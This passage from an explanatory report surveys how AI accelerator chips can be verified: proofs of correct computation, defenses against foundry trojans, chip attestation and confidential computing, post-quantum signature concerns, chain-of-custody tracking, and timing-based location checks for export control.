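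3. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 6, for which the new formula gives 51. It works out *h*(4, 6) for itself and also gets 51.

To claim a false total of 16, the fast chip would have to send a different first formula, such as 5 + 6*z*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost always gives a wrong value at the checker's random number. Here it gives 29 instead of 25. The fast chip then has to support the 29 with another false formula, and the checker finds the error in the last step unless one of the random numbers falls where a false line crosses the true one.

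Adding four numbers directly would be easier, but each extra variable doubles the number of values and adds only one round, so a sum of about a million values takes 20 rounds. In a layered computation, the value needed in the last step depends on the results of the previous layer. The chips therefore repeat the procedure layer by layer until they reach the original input, which the checker has.

For *d* layers of *G* operations each, computing the result directly takes about *d*·*G* steps. The checker needs about *d*·log *G*, plus time to process the inputs and outputs, while the fast chip needs about *d*·*G*·log *G*. The probability of accepting a wrong result is below

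(log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 5*d*·log<sub>2</sub> *G*) / *p*,

where *m* is the number of outputs. With 20 layers, 16,384 operations and outputs per layer, and *p* near 2<sup>61</sup>, that is less than one in 10<sup>15</sup>. No amount of computing power would improve the fast chip's odds.

### What it cost and where it paid

The researchers designed both chips, as a system called Zebra, but did not manufacture them. They estimated the costs from simulations and standard scaling rules, assuming a trusted foundry at 350 nm and an untrusted one at 7 nm. Walfish (2016), in slides also titled *Verifiable ASICs*, dates these technologies to 1997 and 2017.

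They tried two computations. The number theoretic transform is a relative of the Fourier transform used in signal processing and some encryption. Point multiplication on Curve25519 is a common step in setting up encrypted connections.

| Computation | Checker's energy (µJ) | Fast chip's energy (µJ) | Compared with a trusted chip alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transform, 64 points | about 380 | under 1 | Worse |
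| Transform, 1,024 points | about 2,700 | about 16 | About equal |
| Transform, 8,192 points | about 17,000 | about 220 | 2 to 3 times better |
| Curve25519, 682 in parallel (one stage) | about 92,000 | about 1,300 | About 2 times better |

The checker uses almost all the energy, so improving the fast chip would barely help. The gains are modest because the checker still has a lot to do. In the example with 20 layers of 16,384 operations, half of them multiplications, the checker does about 100,000 multiplications by the paper's simplified formula, compared with about 164,000 for direct computation. Nearly all of the checker's multiplications go into processing the inputs and outputs.

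Zebra outperformed the trusted chip working alone only when the trusted chip's technology was more than a decade behind the untrusted chip's and the computation had tens of thousands of operations. The computation also has to consist naturally of additions and multiplications, because comparisons, single-bit operations and memory lookups become very large when written in that form. Wahby and colleagues say that a buyer who trusts a modern processor should probably just run the computation on it. Even where Zebra outperforms the trusted chip, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation unchecked on the untrusted chip.

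These figures also leave out the material that must be prepared in advance for the checker to use in each run. Preparing it takes about as much work as the computation itself. The proposal for Zebra is to prepare the material centrally, share it among thousands of checkers and deliver it on encrypted hard drives. At 10,000 runs a second, a 10-terabyte drive would hold enough for about a day.

*Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, calls that assumption "preposterous". Their system, Giraffe, runs many copies of one computation on different inputs, so the preparation is done only once. With all energy use counted, Giraffe broke even with the trusted chip at about 30 copies. Above that number, it used a fifth of the trusted chip's energy on an image-matching task. It did less well on manufacturing cost, because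 larger computations need a larger fast chip.

### When the chip holds secrets

Zebra ensures that accepted results are correct, which is not enough for a chip that holds a secret key. Ateniese, Kiayias and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Outsourcing of Cryptographic Circuits Manufacturing*, point out that a trojan could put parts of the key into results that the checker rejects. Anyone who sees the rejected results could then read the key.

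They therefore set a stricter standard. A designer splits a circuit into parts that untrusted factories can make and parts built in-house, and building the in-house parts must take much less effort than building the whole circuit. The assembled chip counts as secure if, no matter how the factories altered their parts, an attacker who uses it learns only what the original circuit's answers would reveal.

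Ateniese and colleagues meet the standard with a single untrusted factory by using in-house parts to encode the inputs, so that the outsourced chip computes on data it cannot read. The in-house parts also check the proofs and supply random numbers. The researchers show that this is possible in theory but did not build a chip. The standard covers only the chip's normal inputs and outputs, so it does not rule out a hidden antenna.

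### Do newer proofs come near AI workloads?

Matrix multiplications, which make up most of a neural network's computation, suit the sumcheck protocol well. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the other steps are harder. Functions that are not simple sums and products need table lookups, and the proof has to account for every intermediate value.

In 2016, producing a proof typically took at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself. The gap has since narrowed a great deal. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system took 147.7 seconds to prove a computation that ran in 0.095 seconds on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The proof therefore took about 1,600 times as long as the computation. By splitting the proof into parts and working on them in parallel, the researchers made proving up to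 6.8 times faster.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves the output of models with about 32 billion parameters on a single GPU, which takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the output. One processor core checks the proof in 19 to 56 seconds. Running such a model on 4,096 tokens takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, assuming two operations per parameter per token. Checking is therefore much faster than recomputing, which would take more than 40 minutes on a core that performs 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second. Solberg also describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system for a model with 400 billion parameters, which by default proves only the next token after a stretch of text.

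A slow trusted processor could therefore check a large model's answers today, but an accelerator that proved everything it did would spend about 98% of its time on proofs. The proofs also cover a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, and in one test Solberg's version chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A correct answer also does not show that the accelerator did not leak the user's prompt.

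Some researchers accept weaker guarantees to save time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. The paper's own protocol reveals only some of the intermediate values, and checking takes 12 milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation for only a sample of a model's layers and was tested on a model with 70 billion parameters, though in a single run. Sampling is well suited to catching a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but it is much weaker against a trojan that corrupts one rare answer.

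Proofs of training are further behind. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, a small adjustment to a finished model, takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by certifying only that the finished model reaches a stated result on an auditor's inputs, not that the chips performed each training step correctly. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the proof took 53 seconds to produce and 0.4 seconds to check.

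### Hiding the design from the foundry

A foundry that doesn't know what a circuit does will find it harder to add a useful trojan. In split manufacturing, an untrusted advanced foundry makes the transistors and the finest wiring, and a trusted foundry adds the upper metal layers, which have coarser lines that an older factory can print. The untrusted foundry sees millions of cells but not all the connections between them.

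In split manufacturing, the untrusted factory can often guess the missing connections because design software places connected cells close together to keep wires short. Designers can make guessing harder by rearranging the cells or moving more wires to the upper layers, but this makes the chip larger or slower. The two factories also need compatible processes and must align their layers precisely on half-finished wafers. IARPA funded trials in the 2010s, but split manufacturing has not become normal practice for commercial chips.

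Logic locking keeps production at one foundry but withholds a key from it. The designer adds gates that depend on secret key bits. A simple example is an XOR gate on a wire, which passes the signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. Someone the designer trusts loads the key after manufacturing, and without it the chip gives wrong results. Any extra chips the foundry makes on the side are therefore useless unless someone finds the key.

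Researchers have broken nearly every locking scheme of the past decade or so. In most attacks, the attacker has the locked design and a working chip bought on the open market, and uses the chip's outputs to rule out wrong keys until only correct ones remain. Later schemes made each output rule out very few keys, but then a chip with a wrong key worked almost perfectly, or attackers could identify the added circuit and remove it.

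Some defenders reply that the attacks assume too much access, and they block the test circuits that an attacker would use to query a working chip. Others have concluded that the field lacked clear definitions of security and have begun to publish schemes with mathematical proofs. One of these schemes borrows a cryptographic method for computing on disguised circuits and, unlike most schemes, does not need tamper-proof memory for the key. None of these defenses stops a trojan that an attacker can build without understanding the design, such as one that disables the chip.

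### Leaving no room for extra circuits

A layout always has some gaps, because the wires need space and the cells never fit together perfectly. Designers normally close them with filler cells, and a foundry could replace some of these with a trojan. Designers can instead fill the gaps with working gates and connect them into a circuit that tests itself. If the foundry removes some of the gates, the circuit should return the wrong answer.

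The extra gates add little or no area, but they use some power and wiring space, and some gaps are too small for them. A foundry could also make room by redrawing other cells more compactly, or build a smaller circuit that returns the expected answer. The backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues built from look-alike cells needed no empty space.

### Several suppliers that must agree

A buyer could also order the same function from two foundries, run both chips on the same inputs and have a trusted processor compare the results. If the results differ, a third chip can show which one is probably wrong. The buyer pays for every chip and for adapting the design to each foundry's process. Wahby and colleagues estimate that a full set of masks for the newest processes costs several million dollars.

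The comparison fails if the foundries collude, and few foundries can make leading chips. AI chips are also harder to compare because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds its results. Solberg notes that the output can change with the software and the order of the additions. The comparison must therefore either tolerate small differences, in which a trojan could hide information, or require exactly reproducible arithmetic.

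Simple duplication also gives every chip all the data. Ateniese and colleagues avoid this in a design that uses chips from several manufacturers, by splitting each input into random shares. To share a number *x* among three chips, the trusted part picks random numbers *a* and *b* and gives the chips *a*, *b* and *x* − *a* − *b*, all modulo a prime. Any two of these shares are not enough to work out *x*. Each chip can add its shares of different numbers on its own, but multiplying shared numbers usually requires the chips to exchange messages. This would be a heavy burden for an accelerator, which does little besides multiply. With a suitable protocol, the data stays secret as long as at least one manufacturer is honest.

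*Private Circuits III* combines shares of this kind with testing. Because the shares are random, an attacker cannot send a trojan a secret code through the inputs. The trojan could still count the runs and wait until testing is over, so the tester keeps the number of tests secret. According to Ateniese and colleagues, the chip is secure with a probability of at least

1 − (*q*/*t*)<sup>ℓ/2</sup>,

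where *q* is the number of times an attacker uses the chip, *t* is the number of tests, and ℓ is the number of copies of the outsourced parts. With ten copies and ten times as many tests as uses, the probability is 99.999%. Researchers have since built a prototype from several commercial FPGAs on one board. But *t* must be larger than *q*, so the chip would go through more runs in testing than in its whole working life. That might be acceptable for a device that signs a few documents a day, but not for an accelerator that runs around the clock.

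### The part that still has to be trusted

Each of these schemes relies on something that the untrusted foundry did not make or cannot influence. Zebra needs a complete trusted chip as its checker. In its comparisons, the checker was as large as the chip that would have done the whole job alone, so the gains were in energy and speed. Sharing data among several manufacturers requires much less trusted circuitry, only enough to split the inputs and reassemble the results. Logic locking depends on whoever loads the key, and a self-testing filler circuit depends on whoever reads its answer.

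The trusted part is usually older or slower, because the buyer would not need these methods if a trusted foundry could make the whole chip on the newest process. Wahby and colleagues suggest running the checker on an existing processor made before trojans became a concern. Someone also has to assemble the system so that the untrusted chip can communicate only with the checker.

A defense ministry can give this work to a domestic foundry, but two rival states may have no foundry that both trust. Some treaty proposals therefore rely on simple devices that both sides can inspect, placed around the AI chips.

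## What does a chip's own attestation prove?

Recent accelerators can, on request, sign a statement about their identity and the firmware they are running, which a customer can check remotely in software. This evidence is much easier to obtain than a microscope inspection or a mathematical proof. A valid signature is strong evidence of which key signed the statement and, if the root of trust is sound, of which firmware the chip loaded, but it is almost no evidence about the chip's circuits.

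### One attestation, step by step

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and should never leave the chip. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot make one.

Suppose a company rents an accelerator and wants to know what is running on it before sending any data. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on hardware supply chains from a cryptocurrency research group, follows the process from the factory onward. With a few details added, it goes roughly like this:

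1. At the factory, the chip receives or generates its private key. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, as a promise that the key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model.
2. When the chip starts, a small program fixed in the silicon computes a hash of the first piece of firmware and then runs it. That piece hashes the next one before running it, and so on. This is measured boot. Many chips also use secure boot, which refuses to run firmware that the maker has not signed.
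3. The customer sends a challenge, a long random number chosen for this one occasion.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the challenge together and returns them as its report.
5. The customer checks the report with the chip's public key, then checks the chip's certificate with the key above it, and continues up the chain to the maker's root certificate, which the customer already has.
6. The customer compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware.

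The challenge prevents the data center's operator from replaying an old, good report after installing different firmware. If the challenge is 256 bits long, an operator with a billion old reports would have less than one chance in 10<sup>68</sup> of holding one that matched.

The certificate chain ends with the maker, and no mathematical check can show that the maker is trustworthy. Nvidia also publishes the approved hashes for its GPUs, so one company designs the chip, certifies its key and decides which firmware is acceptable. Many customers leave the checking to an attestation service. Flashbots points out that they must then also trust the service not to issue false certificates.

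### DICE and SPDM

Two industry standards cover much of this process. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from the Trusted Computing Group, ties a chip's keys to its firmware. The chip starts with a secret that only its first boot program can read. Each stage then computes a secret for the next one:

*s*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *F*(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>, *h*<sub>*n*+1</sub>),

where *s*<sub>*n*</sub> is the current stage's secret, *h*<sub>*n*+1</sub> is the hash of the next piece of firmware, and *F* is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. Each stage uses its secret to make keys and erases the secret before handing over control.

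If someone alters the second piece of firmware, *h*<sub>2</sub> changes, and so do *s*<sub>2</sub> and every later secret. The altered firmware therefore gets different keys than the genuine firmware had, and the existing certificates do not match them. The scheme fails if anyone learns the starting secret, because that person can calculate all the others. Caliptra, the shared root of trust for data center chips, uses DICE.

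SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the standards group DMTF, defines the messages a computer uses to request a component's certificates, send it a challenge, ask for signed measurements and set up an encrypted connection with it.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how attestation works on Nvidia's H100. The driver, running in the customer's protected part of the machine, opens an SPDM session with a processor on the GPU. The two agree on a shared secret and use it to derive the keys for all later traffic between them. The GPU signs its report with a key derived from identities embedded in the silicon. The researchers had to infer some of this, including which part of the GPU generates the report, from indirect evidence.

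### Where the key comes from

The simplest way to give a chip a key is to generate the key elsewhere and burn it into the chip's fuses, tiny links that the factory can permanently change. Flashbots rejects this method because inspecting the chip later would not reveal whether someone had kept a copy of the key.

A chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise and store it in fuses, as Apple's Secure Enclave does. The private key then need not exist anywhere else. But blown fuses are relatively large, so someone with the right microscope might be able to read them.

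A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that avoids storing the key by turning small, accidental differences between transistors into a number specific to that chip. One common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on which side of the cell is slightly stronger. The maker cannot choose these values or build a second chip with the same ones. According to Bellemare, probing most PUFs should also destroy the key, though the limits of PUFs need more study.

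Heat, voltage and noise make some cells read differently from one start to the next, so a PUF needs error correction. Suppose each cell has a 5% chance of flipping at each start. A 256-bit key read from 256 cells would be correct only about twice in a million starts. If the chip instead uses 15 cells for each bit, it can store a public note, when it makes the key, of which of the other 14 cells differed from the first. At each later start, it inverts the readings of the cells marked as different, so that all 15 are guesses at the same bit, and takes a majority vote. The whole key is then wrong only about once in 21,000 starts. If the cells are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the note does not reveal the key.

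Flashbots favors combining a PUF with a random key that the chip generates only when it reaches an inspector or its operator. As many as ten parties can have access to a chip during packaging and testing, but they couldn't steal the random key because it wouldn't exist yet. Someone would still have to certify the new public key, and would need to know that it came from the right chip.

A PUF protects a chip's key well against a manufacturer that builds the chip as designed and then tries to learn the key, but much less well against one that changes the design. A dishonest manufacturer could add a circuit that leaks the PUF's output, or replace the PUF with a formula whose results it can predict, and the keys would look just as random from outside.

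### What a valid report leaves open

Bellemare lists six assumptions behind trust in commercial chips of this kind: the design is secure, the factory followed it, nobody learned the root key during manufacturing, nobody with physical access can extract the key cheaply, computations do not leak secrets through side channels such as power draw, and nobody can forge an attestation. A valid report does not confirm any of these assumptions, and it is evidence about the firmware only to the extent that they hold.

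Someone who has copied a chip's key can write a program that signs any hashes they choose. The customer would see a valid certificate, a correct challenge and the hashes of approved firmware, and could send secret data to an ordinary computer with no protection. Nothing in the report would distinguish the copy from the chip. Use of the same key in two places at once might reveal the fraud, but only to someone who saw both reports.

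An attestation report can be true even if the chip contains a hidden circuit. The hashes in the report cover firmware, and adding gates to the silicon doesn't change the firmware. An accelerator with a trojan that leaks data on a secret signal could therefore run the approved firmware and report it correctly. If the trojan were in the root of trust, the chip could also run one program and report the hash of another.

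Certificates do not help if the maker is dishonest. Crypto AG could have issued valid certificates for its weakened encryption machines. An ordinary attestation report also does not establish where the chip is; that requires separate location checks.

Attestation is more useful against people further down the supply chain. A reseller who substitutes a fake accelerator would need a certified key, and an operator who installs unapproved firmware would produce the wrong hash. Fake chips and unapproved firmware are probably more common than trojans in the silicon, and a customer can check every chip for them daily at almost no cost.

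### Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips

The main commercial use of attestation is confidential computing, which is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing a customer's data while the machine works on it. The customer's work runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the processor encrypts that virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never has. Nvidia introduced a version for GPUs with the H100 and now offers it on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

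The customer needs evidence from both the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell setup in which an Intel processor signs a statement about the virtual machine and the GPU supplies its own report. The GPU releases its session keys only after the certificates pass verification. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the processor's and GPU's evidence together for the H100 and B200.

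Nvidia describes GPU attestation as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and running authentic Nvidia firmware. "Genuine" here can only mean that the device has access to a key that Nvidia certified.

Newer chips protect data more completely. On the H100, data is encrypted between the processor and the GPU, but not in the GPU's memory or on the direct NVLink connections between GPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), several H100s therefore have to exchange data through the host to keep it protected. The Blackwell generation also encrypts the memory and NVLink.

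The slowdown from this protection depends mainly on how much data crosses between the processor and the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured language models running on an H100 and found that throughput fell by 4 to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested a less favorable case, in which a single H100 kept swapping models in and out of its memory, and found that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without the protection. Nvidia reports minimal slowdown on Blackwell from its own test, which ran the Qwen 3.5 model with various input lengths and numbers of simultaneous requests but did not cover training.

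Confidential computing is designed to protect against software attacks by the operator, but it largely relies on the operator to keep the hardware physically secure. In Nvidia's threat model for one such system, the host's operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and the cloud provider are all untrusted. But Nvidia's white paper on the H100 puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope.

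In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation on widely used processors. Intel and AMD responded that these products are not designed to resist such attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs.

A company renting GPUs from a large cloud provider may accept that answer, since the provider has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. It is a poor answer for a compute agreement because the guards would work for the Prover.

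### Algorithms that cannot be changed

Even if a chip is perfectly built and nobody has copied its key, its attestation depends on the signature algorithm. Anyone who could calculate the chip's private key from its public key could forge its reports without touching the chip. If they could calculate the private key behind the maker's root certificate, they could also create certificates for chips that don't exist.

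Most chips sign with RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. NIST has standardized replacements that should resist such an attack, including ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys. Its final transition plan, Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), came out in October. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) reports that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. Accelerators bought today could still be running then.

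The danger became more pressing on December 2, 2026, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. It singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because they may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and told operators to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. The advice came shortly before a January 1 deadline in the NSA's transition rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

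The agencies did not identify the weakened algorithms, but two outsiders have made informed guesses. The NSA told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves but did not list RSA or the larger curve P-384. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thinks RSA and P-384 might serve as a stopgap. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) reads the advisory in much the same way and adds that Chrome and Mozilla are moving away from the 256-bit curve P-256.

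If they are right, the two halves of a confidential computing check may differ in strength. Nvidia's GPU reports use P-384, while Intel's established attestation format for its processors uses P-256. A customer who relies on both halves would be only as safe as the weaker one.

Garrett notes that most TPMs (separate chips that hold a computer's identity key) that are more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, which signs much more slowly. He also warns against abandoning them too quickly. He estimates that physically extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, extracting the key is the cheaper attack, and a P-256 key inside a TPM may still be safer than a stronger key on a disk. Nobody outside the companies and agencies involved knows how much breaking P-256 would cost.

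The replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, came under scrutiny in the same week. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the type of mathematical problem that underlies both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Breaking even the weakest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, much more than the best earlier attacks need. The attack gains its advantage as each lattice component grows, but the standards get stronger by adding components of a fixed size.

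CIRG expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the transition, because breaking the older algorithms would take a far smaller quantum computer. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it was still confident in its standards and urged organizations to speed up the transition. Valsorda finds the result reassuring because it suggests that AI companies have been looking for weaknesses in the new standards and have found none that are practical to exploit.

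The harder advice for chip designers is to stay flexible. CIRG recommends systems that can replace an algorithm quickly, and NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) extends that goal to hardware and firmware. A chip's first boot program is permanent and can't adopt a new algorithm in an update, as a web browser can, so its designers must choose the algorithms years before anyone knows which will last. They can include two algorithms of different types, or leave spare memory and processing power for later ones, as the NSA advises.

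Newer designs have begun to support post-quantum algorithms. DMTF added them to SPDM in 2025, and Caliptra's second version includes circuits for them. An update could also give some older chips a post-quantum key, but the new key would normally have to be signed with the old one. Anyone who could forge the old key's signature could then pass off their own key as the chip's.

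## How are chips followed from the factory to the data center?

An attestation report doesn't show who has handled a chip or where it is now. Companies track both with a chain of custody, a record of who held the chip at each step, backed by seals and checks. A good chain of custody can expose theft, counterfeits and swaps, but not a trojan that was already in the chip when the record began. Once a chip is running, a server at a known location can also time its reply to calculate the farthest away it could be. Congress is considering a bill that would make exporters check where their AI chips end up, possibly with this method.

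### From wafer to rack

Foundries process wafers in numbered lots, and many chips carry a number in their fuses that identifies the lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it. The test log lists that number with the chip's results. The packaging plant links the number to the serial number on the package, the board maker links the package to a board, and the server builder links the board to a server. Someone with all these records could trace an accelerator in a rack back to a specific position on a wafer. But the records belong to several companies, and buyers rarely see them all.

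SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) describes a proposal from Prabhu Jayanna of AMD to keep a permanent, searchable record of every major step from the wafer to distribution. Digital signatures would link the design files, the factory's data and the finished chip, and outside auditors would check the result. SEMI's summary also says that signatures prevent trojan insertion, which overstates what they can do. A signature on a layout file shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but it doesn't show that the foundry printed it faithfully. If the foundry altered the masks, every altered chip would still have a genuine entry in the record.

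Logs can also help an auditor detect chips that a foundry makes beyond the number ordered. A standard 300 mm wafer holds roughly 60 large accelerator dies, so the auditor can compare the number of wafers started with the number of chips delivered and scrapped. But a foundry could hide working chips by reporting them as failures. If it processed 1,000 wafers and overstated its failure rate by one percentage point, it could divert about 600 working chips while its totals still added up. The auditor would have to count the scrapped dies to notice.

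Anyone can copy a printed serial number onto a fake. A fake without a certified key would fail attestation, but only if someone switched it on and ran the check. A stolen chip would pass because it still has its own key, so an inspector would also need a list of stolen chips or registered owners to catch it.

For whole servers, the Trusted Computing Group has a standard for platform certificates, which are signed lists of components. The server's maker lists the installed parts with their serial numbers, signs the list and ties it to the server's identity key. When the server arrives, the buyer's software reads the serial numbers again and compares them with the list. This check can find a memory module or an accelerator that someone swapped on the way. It will miss an extra component that never identifies itself. It will also miss a replacement that reports the old part's serial number,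 unless the part also has to sign a challenge.

### Seals and inspections

Companies once had employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it would be very hard to repeat for millions of individual chips.

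Shippers use numbered seals and tape or wrapping that tears visibly. They can send the seal numbers separately so that the recipient can notice a replaced seal. An intact seal is weak evidence if it is easy to copy, and the NSA reportedly closed intercepted boxes with a factory seal. An intact seal also doesn't show what happened before the box was packed.

When chips arrive, inspectors can check the seals, compare serial numbers with the shipping list and look for signs of relabeling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) summarizes a 2026 US indictment describing how people allegedly defeated such checks. The indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers allegedly replaced servers that had already gone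 to China, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's credentials and test that the equipment works. For stronger confirmation, they suggest having a powered-on chip sign an attestation.

### Chips that go astray

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says AI chips are indisputably reaching unauthorized countries, including China, but that the exact volume is unknown. Most of the figures come from journalists. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports location checks, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000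 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never before acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled to China. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Both statements could be true because, according to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after distributors or resellers sell the chips on, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert them. But exporters must look into warning signs and may not deliberately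 avoid learning about them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald therefore looked for checks that could start within about a year and that private companies could help carry out. Their ratings are based on judgment rather than testing.

| Check | Rated effectiveness | What could defeat it |
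|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through shipping documents | Low | Forged papers, hidden company ownership |
| On-site inspection | High | Dummy servers, false labels |
| Live video of the data center | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Asking for random chips to be sent in | High | Relabeled chips, replicas |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Misleading delays, compromised servers |

To make the random requests, BIS would first have to create a central registry of chips and their owners, then pick serial numbers from it. An owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship each requested chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, and would get it back after the check. If the owner had secretly sold 5% of its chips, requests for 60 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that was missing.

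Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little to a data center's normal work. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing anyway. Their argument is convincing for an owner of 100,000 chips, who would replace about 450 a year. But an owner of 10,000 would replace only about 45, so 60 requests would more than double the work.

Documents and seals can also fail to show where a shipment went. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a device can work while the chips are switched off, but one placed in the packaging no longer shows where the chips are once someone repacks them.

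### Timing a chip's reply

A regulator could also use the signed challenge from attestation to limit how far away a chip is. A landmark server, whose location the regulator knows, sends the challenge and measures the time *t* until the signed reply arrives. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip's distance is at most

*d* = ½ · *v* · *t*,

where *v* is the signal's speed. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use two-thirds of the speed of light, or about 200,000 km per second, which is typical of optical fiber. In one of their tests, the quickest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, for a limit of 79 km. A radio link can carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, which would raise the limit to 118 km. A regulator who expects cheating should use the larger number. The chip also needs time to sign, and at fiber speed each millisecond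 it takes adds 100 km to the limit.

A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because the owner can add delay. The regulator therefore has to require proof that each chip is near an approved landmark and treat failure as a reason to investigate. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest part of China, so a chip that answered a Singapore landmark within 13 milliseconds could not be in China, even with the fastest possible link. The test is much harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer in about one millisecond to show that it was not in China.

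*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that the regulator can draw a circle around each of several landmarks and look for the area where the circles overlap. The size of that area depends on how close the landmarks are. When Alpay and Alpay timed a rented machine in Sofia from 30 landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings could not rule out Reykjavik. With 168 landmarks, they placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They placed an older V100 within 270 km of its claimed site.

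These tests measured how precise the timing is, not how well it resists fraud. For the B200, the replies came from an open network port on the host and were not signed by the GPU. One additional landmark recorded an impossibly fast reply, and Alpay and Alpay discarded that result because the landmark's registered location was probably wrong. A regulator would need landmarks whose positions it could trust.

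*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) judges timing-based location much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version already exists for the H100. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of treaty methods, also considers the approach highly feasible, but expects it to take two to four years.

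Smugglers could cheat in three main ways. They could copy a chip's key, so that a device in an approved country replies for a chip elsewhere. They could take control of a landmark and have it report false times. Or they could keep the chip from replying, by leaving it in a warehouse or running it on a private network in China, and the regulator would learn only that it was missing. CSET still considers timed replies, backed by physical inspections, the best available approach, because they would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that their shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

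A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so a chip could pass a location check while serving a remote user in another country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. At the December hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

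### The Chip Security Act

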